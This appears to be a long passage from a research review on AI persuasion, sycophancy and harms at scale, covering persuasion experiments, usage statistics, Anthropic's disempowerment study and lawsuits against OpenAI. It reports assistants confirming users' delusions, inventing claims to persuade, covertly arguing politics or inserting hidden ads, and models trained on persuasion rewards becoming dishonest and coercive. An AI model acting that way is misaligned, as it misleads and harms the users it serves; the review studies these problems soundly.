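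The two results are compatible because the ordinary AI in the second study was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already offer about as much validation as users want. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found no steady rise in sycophancy over time. If they are right, competition for users may not make assistants much more flattering, but it gives companies little reason to make them less flattering.

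## How assistants persuade, and whether knowing the person helps

Current assistants are very persuasive, but a profile of the listener usually helps them only a little. Much of their power over opinions seems to come from how many factual claims they can make in a short conversation. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system with a good psychological model of people to be good at manipulating them. That suggests an assistant should persuade people better when it knows more about them, and that appeals to values and feelings should work better than a list of facts, but this has mostly not been the case in experiments with about 100,000 participants.

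### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "Britain should build more homes on green-belt land" from 0 to 100, chat with an AI instructed to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. Some of the change in their ratings might have happened anyway, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle. Researchers therefore have a control group chat about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. If both groups start with the same average rating, and afterwards the people who discussed housing average 58 and the control group 49, the persuasive effect is 9 points.

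An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in five moved by 45 points and the rest didn't move. People can also change a rating without giving anything up, so some researchers offer participants a real petition to sign or money to give away. Others contact participants again months later to see how much of the change has lasted.

For a while, AI persuaders seemed to do about as well as human ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies comparing the two, with 17,422 participants. The overall difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, though the results varied a lot between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of those included tested GPT-3.

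### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position on a political issue. The test covered 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the typical effect was 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of its conversations remained.

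The researchers changed the models and their instructions in several ways to see how much each change contributed.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| A reward model choosing each reply (open models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
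| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

Models trained with more computing power were more persuasive, which fits the idea that predicting human text better makes a model better at influencing people. But these models also know more facts, which could explain the result too. Among commercial models, whose makers train them in different ways, scale made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

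Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, a different job from that of the reward models companies use in preference training. At each turn, it chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

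The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. A model told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two strategies did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's core values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. These strategies depend most on understanding the listener, so their worse results are evidence against the view that psychological insight is what makes an AI persuasive.

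The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect much better. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. This is a correlation, and an instruction to use more facts may also change other things about a conversation. But telling the newer GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, to use facts raised its number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25.

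Many of the extra claims were wrong. A fact-checking program rated 81% of all claims accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the model was told to use facts. The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical conversation.

The errors do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors probably arise because a model that has to produce a lot of evidence runs out of true things to say. A listener who changes her mind partly because of an invented statistic has still been misled.

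### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

If persuasion depends on producing many claims quickly, a chatbot should out-persuade even expert debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for cash prizes. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, compared with 12.9 for the AI models.

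The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. After this coaching, their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's, though the improvement could have been due to chance.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. Listeners' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by 12 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

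The comparison was a little unfair to the debaters, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of ready answers might have narrowed the gap. But that would suggest the AI's advantage came from how quickly it could supply material.

Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may look impressive. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. In that case, making many claims partly replaces understanding the listener. A good canvasser might work out that a man's real worry about new housing is its effect on the doctors' surgery, while an AI that makes 37 claims will probably mention the surgery without working out anything about him.

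Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

The AI also outperformed professional canvassers at both changing opinions and raising donations. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. They increased the average donation by about 7p over the control group, while the AI increased it by about 21p. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

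Most of these effects had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had spoken to the AI were no more likely to make a new donation than anyone else.

Facts may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, raising the signing rate by 16 percentage points. The most effective was letting the model choose among all the techniques during the conversation, which raised the rate by 24 points.

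That result leaves some room for psychological skill, since good canvassers choose a technique to suit the listener. But every approach worked fairly well. The effects on signing were also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and getting them to fill in a form is a different task from changing an opponent's mind.

### What a profile adds

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a working paper later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In an experiment with 820 people, those who debated a GPT-4 that had their personal information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated a human. Odds differ from probabilities, so if half the people who debated a human had moved towards the human's view, this would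 mean that about 65% of those who debated the AI had moved towards its view.

This figure compares a personalised AI with a human, so it combines the benefit of the personal data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. People often misread it; *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for instance, cites the journal version's figure, 81.2%, as the gain over a persuader without personal data. Without the data, GPT-4 also did better than the human debaters, but by a smaller margin that could have been chance. This suggests the data helped, but does not show by how much.

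In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared models with and without information about the participant, in experiments with far more people. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In other versions, the researchers trained the model, or the reward model that chose its replies, on this information and nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI. Using the information increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1 point.

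Other researchers have found larger effects with different kinds of information. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants over time, describes work by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's personality or politics had more influence than generic ones, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports Teeny and Matz's argument that demographic details are often the wrong basis for tailoring a message. A message aimed at women over fifty will not do much to persuade a woman over fifty who doesn't think of herself that way.

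Personalisation can also make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both experiments, while appeals written for the right sort beat generic ones in only one. Assistants often guess wrong about users, so personalising their messages could make them less persuasive overall.

Understanding the listener may still matter despite the small effect of profiles in the 2025 experiments, because the models without a profile could still respond to what participants said. A man who says he opposes a new bypass because of the noise has told the model the most useful thing about himself, and it can answer his objection without knowing his age. The experiments measured only how much a profile adds to listening. Measuring the effect of listening itself would require a comparison with a model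 that ignored everything the participant said.

### Persuading someone whose beliefs are hidden

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game called MindGames in which persuasion depends on finding out what the listener thinks. A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals, each with three possible effects. For example, a proposal on AI policy might raise or lower safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the listener to choose proposal A. The listener knows only five and starts out preferring C.

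The persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others, because a listener who knew all nine effects would choose B. The persuader may not lie. Which facts to reveal depends on what the listener already knows and wants. In the original game, the listener was a simple program that answered questions honestly, gave no other information and always chose the best proposal based on the facts it had.

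When the persuader had to discover the program's beliefs by asking, people won 29% of the games, and OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than chance. When the researchers displayed the program's beliefs and preferences on the screen, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. The model could plan very well when it was given this information, but it was poor at finding it out by asking.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in the newer o3. The model won 65% of games when it could see the program's beliefs and 6% when it could not. In the harder version, human persuaders asked about six questions per game and revealed two or three facts. The model asked fewer questions and revealed about five facts, which was usually too many.

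Against real people, o3 did much better. When human listeners acted out preferences the researchers had assigned, it won 51% of the games with hidden beliefs, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though this difference could have been due to chance. It hardly asked any questions, but people, unlike the program, often say what they want without being asked. Some may also have been happy to go along with the persuader when it made them no worse off. Their choices were almost never worse for them than the program's would have been, so they were not simply being fooled.

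In a final experiment, listeners used their own preferences. The model won 10 of 23 games when it had no prior information about the listener and 17 of 18 when it was given the listener's answers to a few survey questions. The gain was far bigger than any in the personalisation studies, and it is what Kumar and Garrabrant's argument would predict. The survey answers were also much more relevant than a person's age or party, because they concerned the effects under discussion.

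But the result is fragile, because Moore and colleagues had excluded more than half of the games, mostly because listeners' first choices did not match the preferences inferred from their survey answers. When they relaxed this rule, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A larger version of this experiment would be one of the most useful tests of whether an AI is more persuasive when it knows what a person thinks and wants.

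### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Persuading people with facts can do them good. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), *Just the Facts*, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and a chatbot responded to their reasons. In one experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100, while average belief in a control group that talked about something else changed by 1.4 points. Of those who had thought their theory more likely true than not, 23% ended up thinking it more likely false. In the researchers' earlier work, the effect was still there two months later.

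In another experiment, the researchers removed one feature at a time to find out why this works. In the main version, belief fell by 10.9 points. It fell by about as much when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds, when they saw the chat as a debate, and when the AI was told only to inform them, which made it much less friendly. But when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In that version, the AI used stories and analogies, and asked people to think of the victims of the events they doubted.

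The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of at least about 6 or 7 points, so friendliness may have helped a little. It also did not test whether tailoring matters, because the AI responded to the participant's own theory in every version. Even the single message sent without a conversation, which had about 79% of the full effect, was written to address that person's reasons.

The same method can also raise belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. With its ordinary safeguards in place, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. Participants thought the AI that promoted the theory gave more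 new information and better arguments than the one that debunked it.

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, but hardly changed its power to debunk them. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. In the experiments without this instruction, a later conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

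The accuracy instruction worked by limiting what the model could say, without limiting what it knew about people. In this case, true claims happened to support the true conclusion. But a persuader can also mislead people with selected true facts, as players must do to win at MindGames, and some of the effect remained even with the instruction in place.

### What withholding psychology would remove

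If assistants persuade people mainly by making many relevant claims, keeping psychology from an AI would improve safety less than Kumar and Garrabrant hoped. In the 2025 experiments, leaving out the profile would take only about 0.4 points from a typical effect of 9.4. An AGI that designed a city's transit system without knowing anything about its reviewers could still make forty claims about tunnels and passenger numbers, more than they had time to check. The reviewers would probably be impressed and might not notice which claims were wrong.

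One good reply is that the models in these experiments had instructions to persuade. A system with no information about its reviewers would have no particular reason to collect the claims most likely to win them over, and might list the problems with its design just as readily. Another is that many claims together are persuasive when they all support the same conclusion, and choosing such claims already requires some information about what the audience will count in the design's favour.

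Choosing what will convince people is itself human modeling in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. To answer someone who doubts the Moon landing by explaining that a rod held up the flag, a model has to represent that person's reason for doubting it. The models had also learned what people accept as a reason by training on an enormous amount of human argument, and none of the experiments removed this general knowledge. The experiments show that an AI needs little advance information about an individual to persuade them, but not that it can do so without a model of people.

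The reward model in the 2025 experiments tests Kumar and Garrabrant's prediction more directly, because it predicted only how far a listener's opinion would move. Using it to choose from a dozen replies, much as in the example of the clinic's reminders, made open models more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. That supports the prediction, though the effect was moderate. The search was also mild, since it only chose among replies the model would have written anyway.

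Training the persuader itself to change minds could have a much stronger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two small models only for shifting the beliefs of simulated listeners. The models became much more persuasive, but also more coercive and less honest. In a test based on Old Bailey court cases, they went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six when the listeners were stubborn. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a finer-grained method that rewards the persuader after every message according to how the listener model's internal beliefs have changed.

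Simulated listeners may be persuaded by things that would not persuade real people, and vice versa. Researchers have barely studied training models on real listeners' reactions, so it is unclear whether strong training of this kind would mostly teach a model to supply more facts or to find each listener's weak points. Companies have an obvious reason to try it, and *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a randomised field test of a sales agent trained on commercial conversations. The 2026 study of debaters and canvassers produced thousands of conversations labelled with how much each one changed the listener's view. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 of them, partly because the rest could be used to train persuasion models.

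## What changes when one assistant serves a billion people

Even the largest persuasion experiment involved fewer than 80,000 people. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to the OpenAI announcements listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). A harm that affects one in 10,000 users each week would have affected 10,000 people a week in November 2023 and 120,000 by the autumn of 2026. Reports of harm should have become about twelve times as common even if the assistant became no more dangerous to each user.

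Serving so many people also changes the kind of risk. They all use a few versions of the same model, so they are exposed to the same mistakes. One company can change the model for everyone within days, and it uses their reactions to decide what to change.

### Small rates and large counts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what percentage of users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The last column of the table applies OpenAI's percentages to 1.2 billion users.

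| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is only an illustration, since the users and the models have changed since 2025. The rows can't be added, because one person may show several signs. Of 800 million users, the number showing at least one sign could range from 1.2 million, if the groups overlapped as much as possible, to nearly 3 million, if they didn't overlap.

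OpenAI also warned that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect enough real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose only one user in 10,000 has symptoms of psychosis or mania, and the detection system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. Out of 800 million users, it would flag 72,000 correctly and about 480,000 by mistake. Together they would make up 0.069% of users, almost exactly OpenAI's estimate, but only 13% of them would have the symptoms. With other error rates, the true number could be higher than the estimate, especially because many people never type anything that reveals their condition.

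Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. Some people have psychotic symptoms in any given week, and a service with 800 million users will have many of them among its customers. If N is the number of users, p₁ the share who show symptoms and p₀ the share of the same people who would have shown them without the assistant, the number of cases due to the assistant is

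N(p₁ − p₀).

OpenAI estimated only p₁. If p₀ were 0.06%, ChatGPT would be adding 80,000 people to the weekly total. At 0.07% it would be adding nobody, and at 0.08% it would be keeping 80,000 people well.

The rate in the general population is a poor guide to p₀, because people in distress may be especially likely to turn to a chatbot. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, in which 13.1% of all respondents and 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21 had asked generative AI for mental health advice. To estimate p₀, researchers could follow people from before they start using an assistant. Companies could also randomly assign users to different versions of a model and compare them, as they already do when they test updates.

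Attachment to ChatGPT is different because it couldn't exist without ChatGPT. But some of these users might otherwise have become just as attached to an online game or a chat forum, so the count still doesn't show how much worse off they are.

A company is more clearly responsible for its assistant's replies. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about mental health and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not say how common such replies had been in ordinary use. On a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 27% to 92%. The remaining 8% cannot be applied to the 560,000 people in the table, because their conversations were mostly easier. The standards are also debatable, since clinicians who rated the replies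 agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The newer figures that OpenAI gave the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 are also percentages of replies. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises the newspaper's report, recent models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but failures can still be common in long conversations. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policies, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one that did.

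Averages can also hide the people most at risk. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). That could still be nearly 20,000 of every million teenage users. OpenAI also said that teenagers stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where they were reminded to take a break, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have stopped anyway.

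### Shared mistakes and sudden changes

Suppose a million people want to know whether two common medicines are safe together, and advisers get this wrong 1% of the time. If each person asks a different pharmacist, and the pharmacists' mistakes are independent, about 10,000 people will get bad advice, almost always give or take 300. If everyone asks a single model that always gives the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that all million people do.

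Real assistants fall somewhere in between, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance. If p is the probability of a mistake and ρ is the correlation between any two users' mistakes, the variance of the number of mistakes among N users is

N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

In the example, the standard deviation is about 100 people when ρ is zero and about 10,000 when ρ is 0.01. So even a slight tendency for users to get the same wrong answer makes a very bad outcome much more likely, though the average number of mistakes stays the same.

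Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. A patient who doubts one pharmacist can ask another. But if she doubts an assistant's wrong answer and asks a friend who used the same assistant, his agreement will seem to confirm it. As in Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, the second opinion is not independent of the first.

Because everyone uses the same model, one decision can affect them all, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did. Fixes reach users just as quickly. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT responds to delusions for all its users, while no government could retrain every therapist in a country within a week. But OpenAI can't undo what people did on the model's advice before the fix.

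A company with so many users can also detect preferences too small for a laboratory to measure. Suppose it shows two versions of an assistant to two groups of users, and about half the ratings from each group are positive. With 1,000 ratings per group, the difference in approval has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a difference of 4 points could be due to chance. With a million ratings per group, the standard error is 0.07 points, and the company will usually detect a difference of 0.2 points. It could then choose a slightly more flattering version because of a preference that no individual user would notice having, and do the same with the next update.

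### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Surveys and experiments can't show how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a user disempowered to the extent that the user has false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would disempower the user.

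To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. A small Claude model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. Other steps grouped similar conversations and summarised them. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only when the human's rating was "severe".

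The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion or inventing information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The rate happens to be close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms during a week. Sharma, McCain and colleagues counted conversations in which the assistant might mislead someone, which is more informative about the assistant's part in the problem.

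The overall rate understates the risk of personal advice. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright fabrication. In some of the worst conversations, users presented technical glitches and coincidences as evidence that someone was following them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Users usually asked for this validation and built on it, and in most such conversations the distortion grew as they went on. In other conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages in full, sometimes with instructions about when to send them, and people seemed to send them unchanged.

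Some transcripts also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma, McCain and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people rarely return to a chat to report what went wrong. However, a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations would make them too high.

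The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. But conversations in which users had acted against their own values got lower ratings than average, probably because those users often knew that something had gone wrong. Ratings can therefore reward harms that users don't notice.

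This supports the prediction that approval rewards looking good over being good, though the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose during the period, most sharply around June 2025. This increase does not prove that newer models were worse, because as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people have mistakes to complain about, and emotional conversations become a larger share of those rated.

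Anthropic's reward model did not simply copy users' ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts, chosen because they tended to produce disempowering answers. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick among them. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little when the model had more to choose from. Training on this reward would probably not have made the problem much worse on such prompts, but it would not have fixed it either.

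### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

The most serious cases have come to light through doctors, journalists and lawyers. Mills Rodrigo mentions a father of three who became convinced that he had discovered a major threat to Canadian national security. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a study of chat logs in which chatbots often reinforced users' delusional beliefs. Because the users were already known to be delusional, such logs can show how chatbots behave towards them but not how common the problem is.

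Hospital records give a better idea of how common AI psychosis is. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, describes a study at one large medical centre, where cases were rare and 61% were first episodes of psychosis. Chatbots may have helped bring on some of these episodes. But psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when people also use chatbots a lot, and someone who has never had an episode is less likely to recognise one. A comparison with first-episode patients who did not use chatbots would help separate these explanations.

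According to Digital Trends, the *Wall Street Journal* counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Some of these people had also used other chatbots. If more than a million users show signs of suicidal intent each week, some will die by suicide whether ChatGPT helps them, harms them or makes no difference. The number of deaths is therefore weak evidence about what caused them. The conversations are better evidence, because they may show that the assistant encouraged someone or gave dangerous advice.

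In 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI after his suicide. They published chats in which, they said, ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In another suit, over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself, lawyers argue that ChatGPT worsened his mental health crisis and failed to direct him to professional help. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that three more suits followed in October 2026, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two from people who blame their psychosis on months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT.

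The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her medication without a doctor's approval. According to their complaint, the chatbot at first recommended medical supervision but later dismissed new symptoms and praised her for avoiding a blood test. She died in February 2026. Her parents' claims remain unproven, and the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death, as IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes* (2026) notes. But if the complaint quotes the chats accurately, the advice was dangerous even if it didn't cause her death.

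GPT-4o features in at least 13 of the lawsuits against OpenAI. The company announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model, and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but many paying users protested and it restored the model for them within days.

Those protests show why it is hard to repair an assistant that people have grown attached to. The users who depend on it most may benefit most from a change, but they are also likely to object most strongly. However, many people who preferred GPT-4o may have just liked its writing or found it comforting, and a company can't tell from the complaints how many were being harmed. Keeping the old model available respects users' choice, but its faults will continue to affect the people who use it.

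### Eight weeks of covert argument

An assistant could also influence a whole population without harming anyone in a way that a doctor or court would notice. It might argue slightly for one side whenever politics came up, and the effects might accumulate over years. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

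Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect may be hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two groups would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions can reduce this.

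Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments like those in the previous section probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Their result is strong evidence against the simplest fear, that an assistant could quietly convert its users on a political issue within a couple of months. It may also help explain why nobody has found much AI persuasion outside experiments. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuaders, we should see signs of them at work. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise expects persuasive ability to be hard to turn into real influence.

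A very small effect could decide a close vote. Suppose 4 million of a country's 10 million voters use the same assistant, and half of them oppose the side its owner prefers. If covert argument converted 1% of those opponents, 20,000 people would switch sides, changing the margin by 40,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total. The effect might be smaller in practice, since people may change their minds about an economic policy more easily than they change their vote.

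The experiment also does not show why covert argument had so little effect. People may resist it, or they may rarely talk to a chatbot about economic policy, which would have given the chatbot few chances to argue. In the second case, the effect could be larger on subjects that people raise every day, such as their health, their relationships or what to buy. The chatbot also argued against what people already believed, whereas a sycophantic assistant agrees with them. The experiment lasted only eight weeks, but people may use an assistant for years, and an average for 3,160 people would hardly reveal a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

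Shopping is one area where covert influence may work better, because people often ask for recommendations. In a study of 179 people, computer scientists compared an ordinary chatbot with one that slipped undisclosed advertisements into its answers and one that labelled them. The researchers report in Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* that the advertisements influenced people's choices. Half of those who saw labelled advertisements said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, yet many participants preferred its answers. The study was small and relied partly on what people said had influenced them.

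Assistants are also starting to act before anyone asks them to. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that can alert users to changes in their email or calendar without a prompt, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). An agent that can start a conversation could also choose its subject. This would weaken the argument that users have to seek out persuasion, though they could still ignore the agent or turn it off.

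If an assistant did gradually influence its users, outsiders might struggle to detect it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla could measure an effect close to zero because they had a comparison group using an unmodified chatbot. When a company gives everybody the same assistant, there is no such group, and researchers would have to separate the assistant's influence from everything else that changes public opinion.

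### Whose aims the harms served

None of this evidence shows an assistant pursuing a goal of its own. When Claude confirmed a user's delusion that they were being followed, it gave the answer the user wanted, which training that rewards approval is enough to explain. No one at Anthropic benefited from the delusion, and the user's wish for confirmation conflicted with their interest in knowing the truth. Some users asked Claude to write messages that they later regretted, so Claude served their immediate aim at the expense of values they cared about more. In the study of advertising, the chatbot served the seller, and the covert arguments about economic policy followed the researchers' instructions.

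The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT served different aims. The plaintiffs in the delusion and suicide cases mostly allege that its flattery served OpenAI's commercial interest in keeping people engaged. Proving that would require evidence of what the company rewarded and why, which the chats alone can't provide. Another suit alleges that a woman used ChatGPT to plan her husband's poisoning, which, if true, means the assistant served a malicious user. Prosecutors dropped their case against her for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times.

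OpenAI has obvious reasons to keep users pleased. Mediasat reports that the company brings in about $10 billion a quarter and that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, though they are only about 8% of its weekly users. Users who enjoy talking to an assistant are more likely to subscribe or to see its advertisements, which both OpenAI and Google have experimented with. But the incentive has limits. A subscriber who chats all day costs more to serve than one who chats less for the same fee, and businesses that use an assistant lose money if it agrees with their mistakes.

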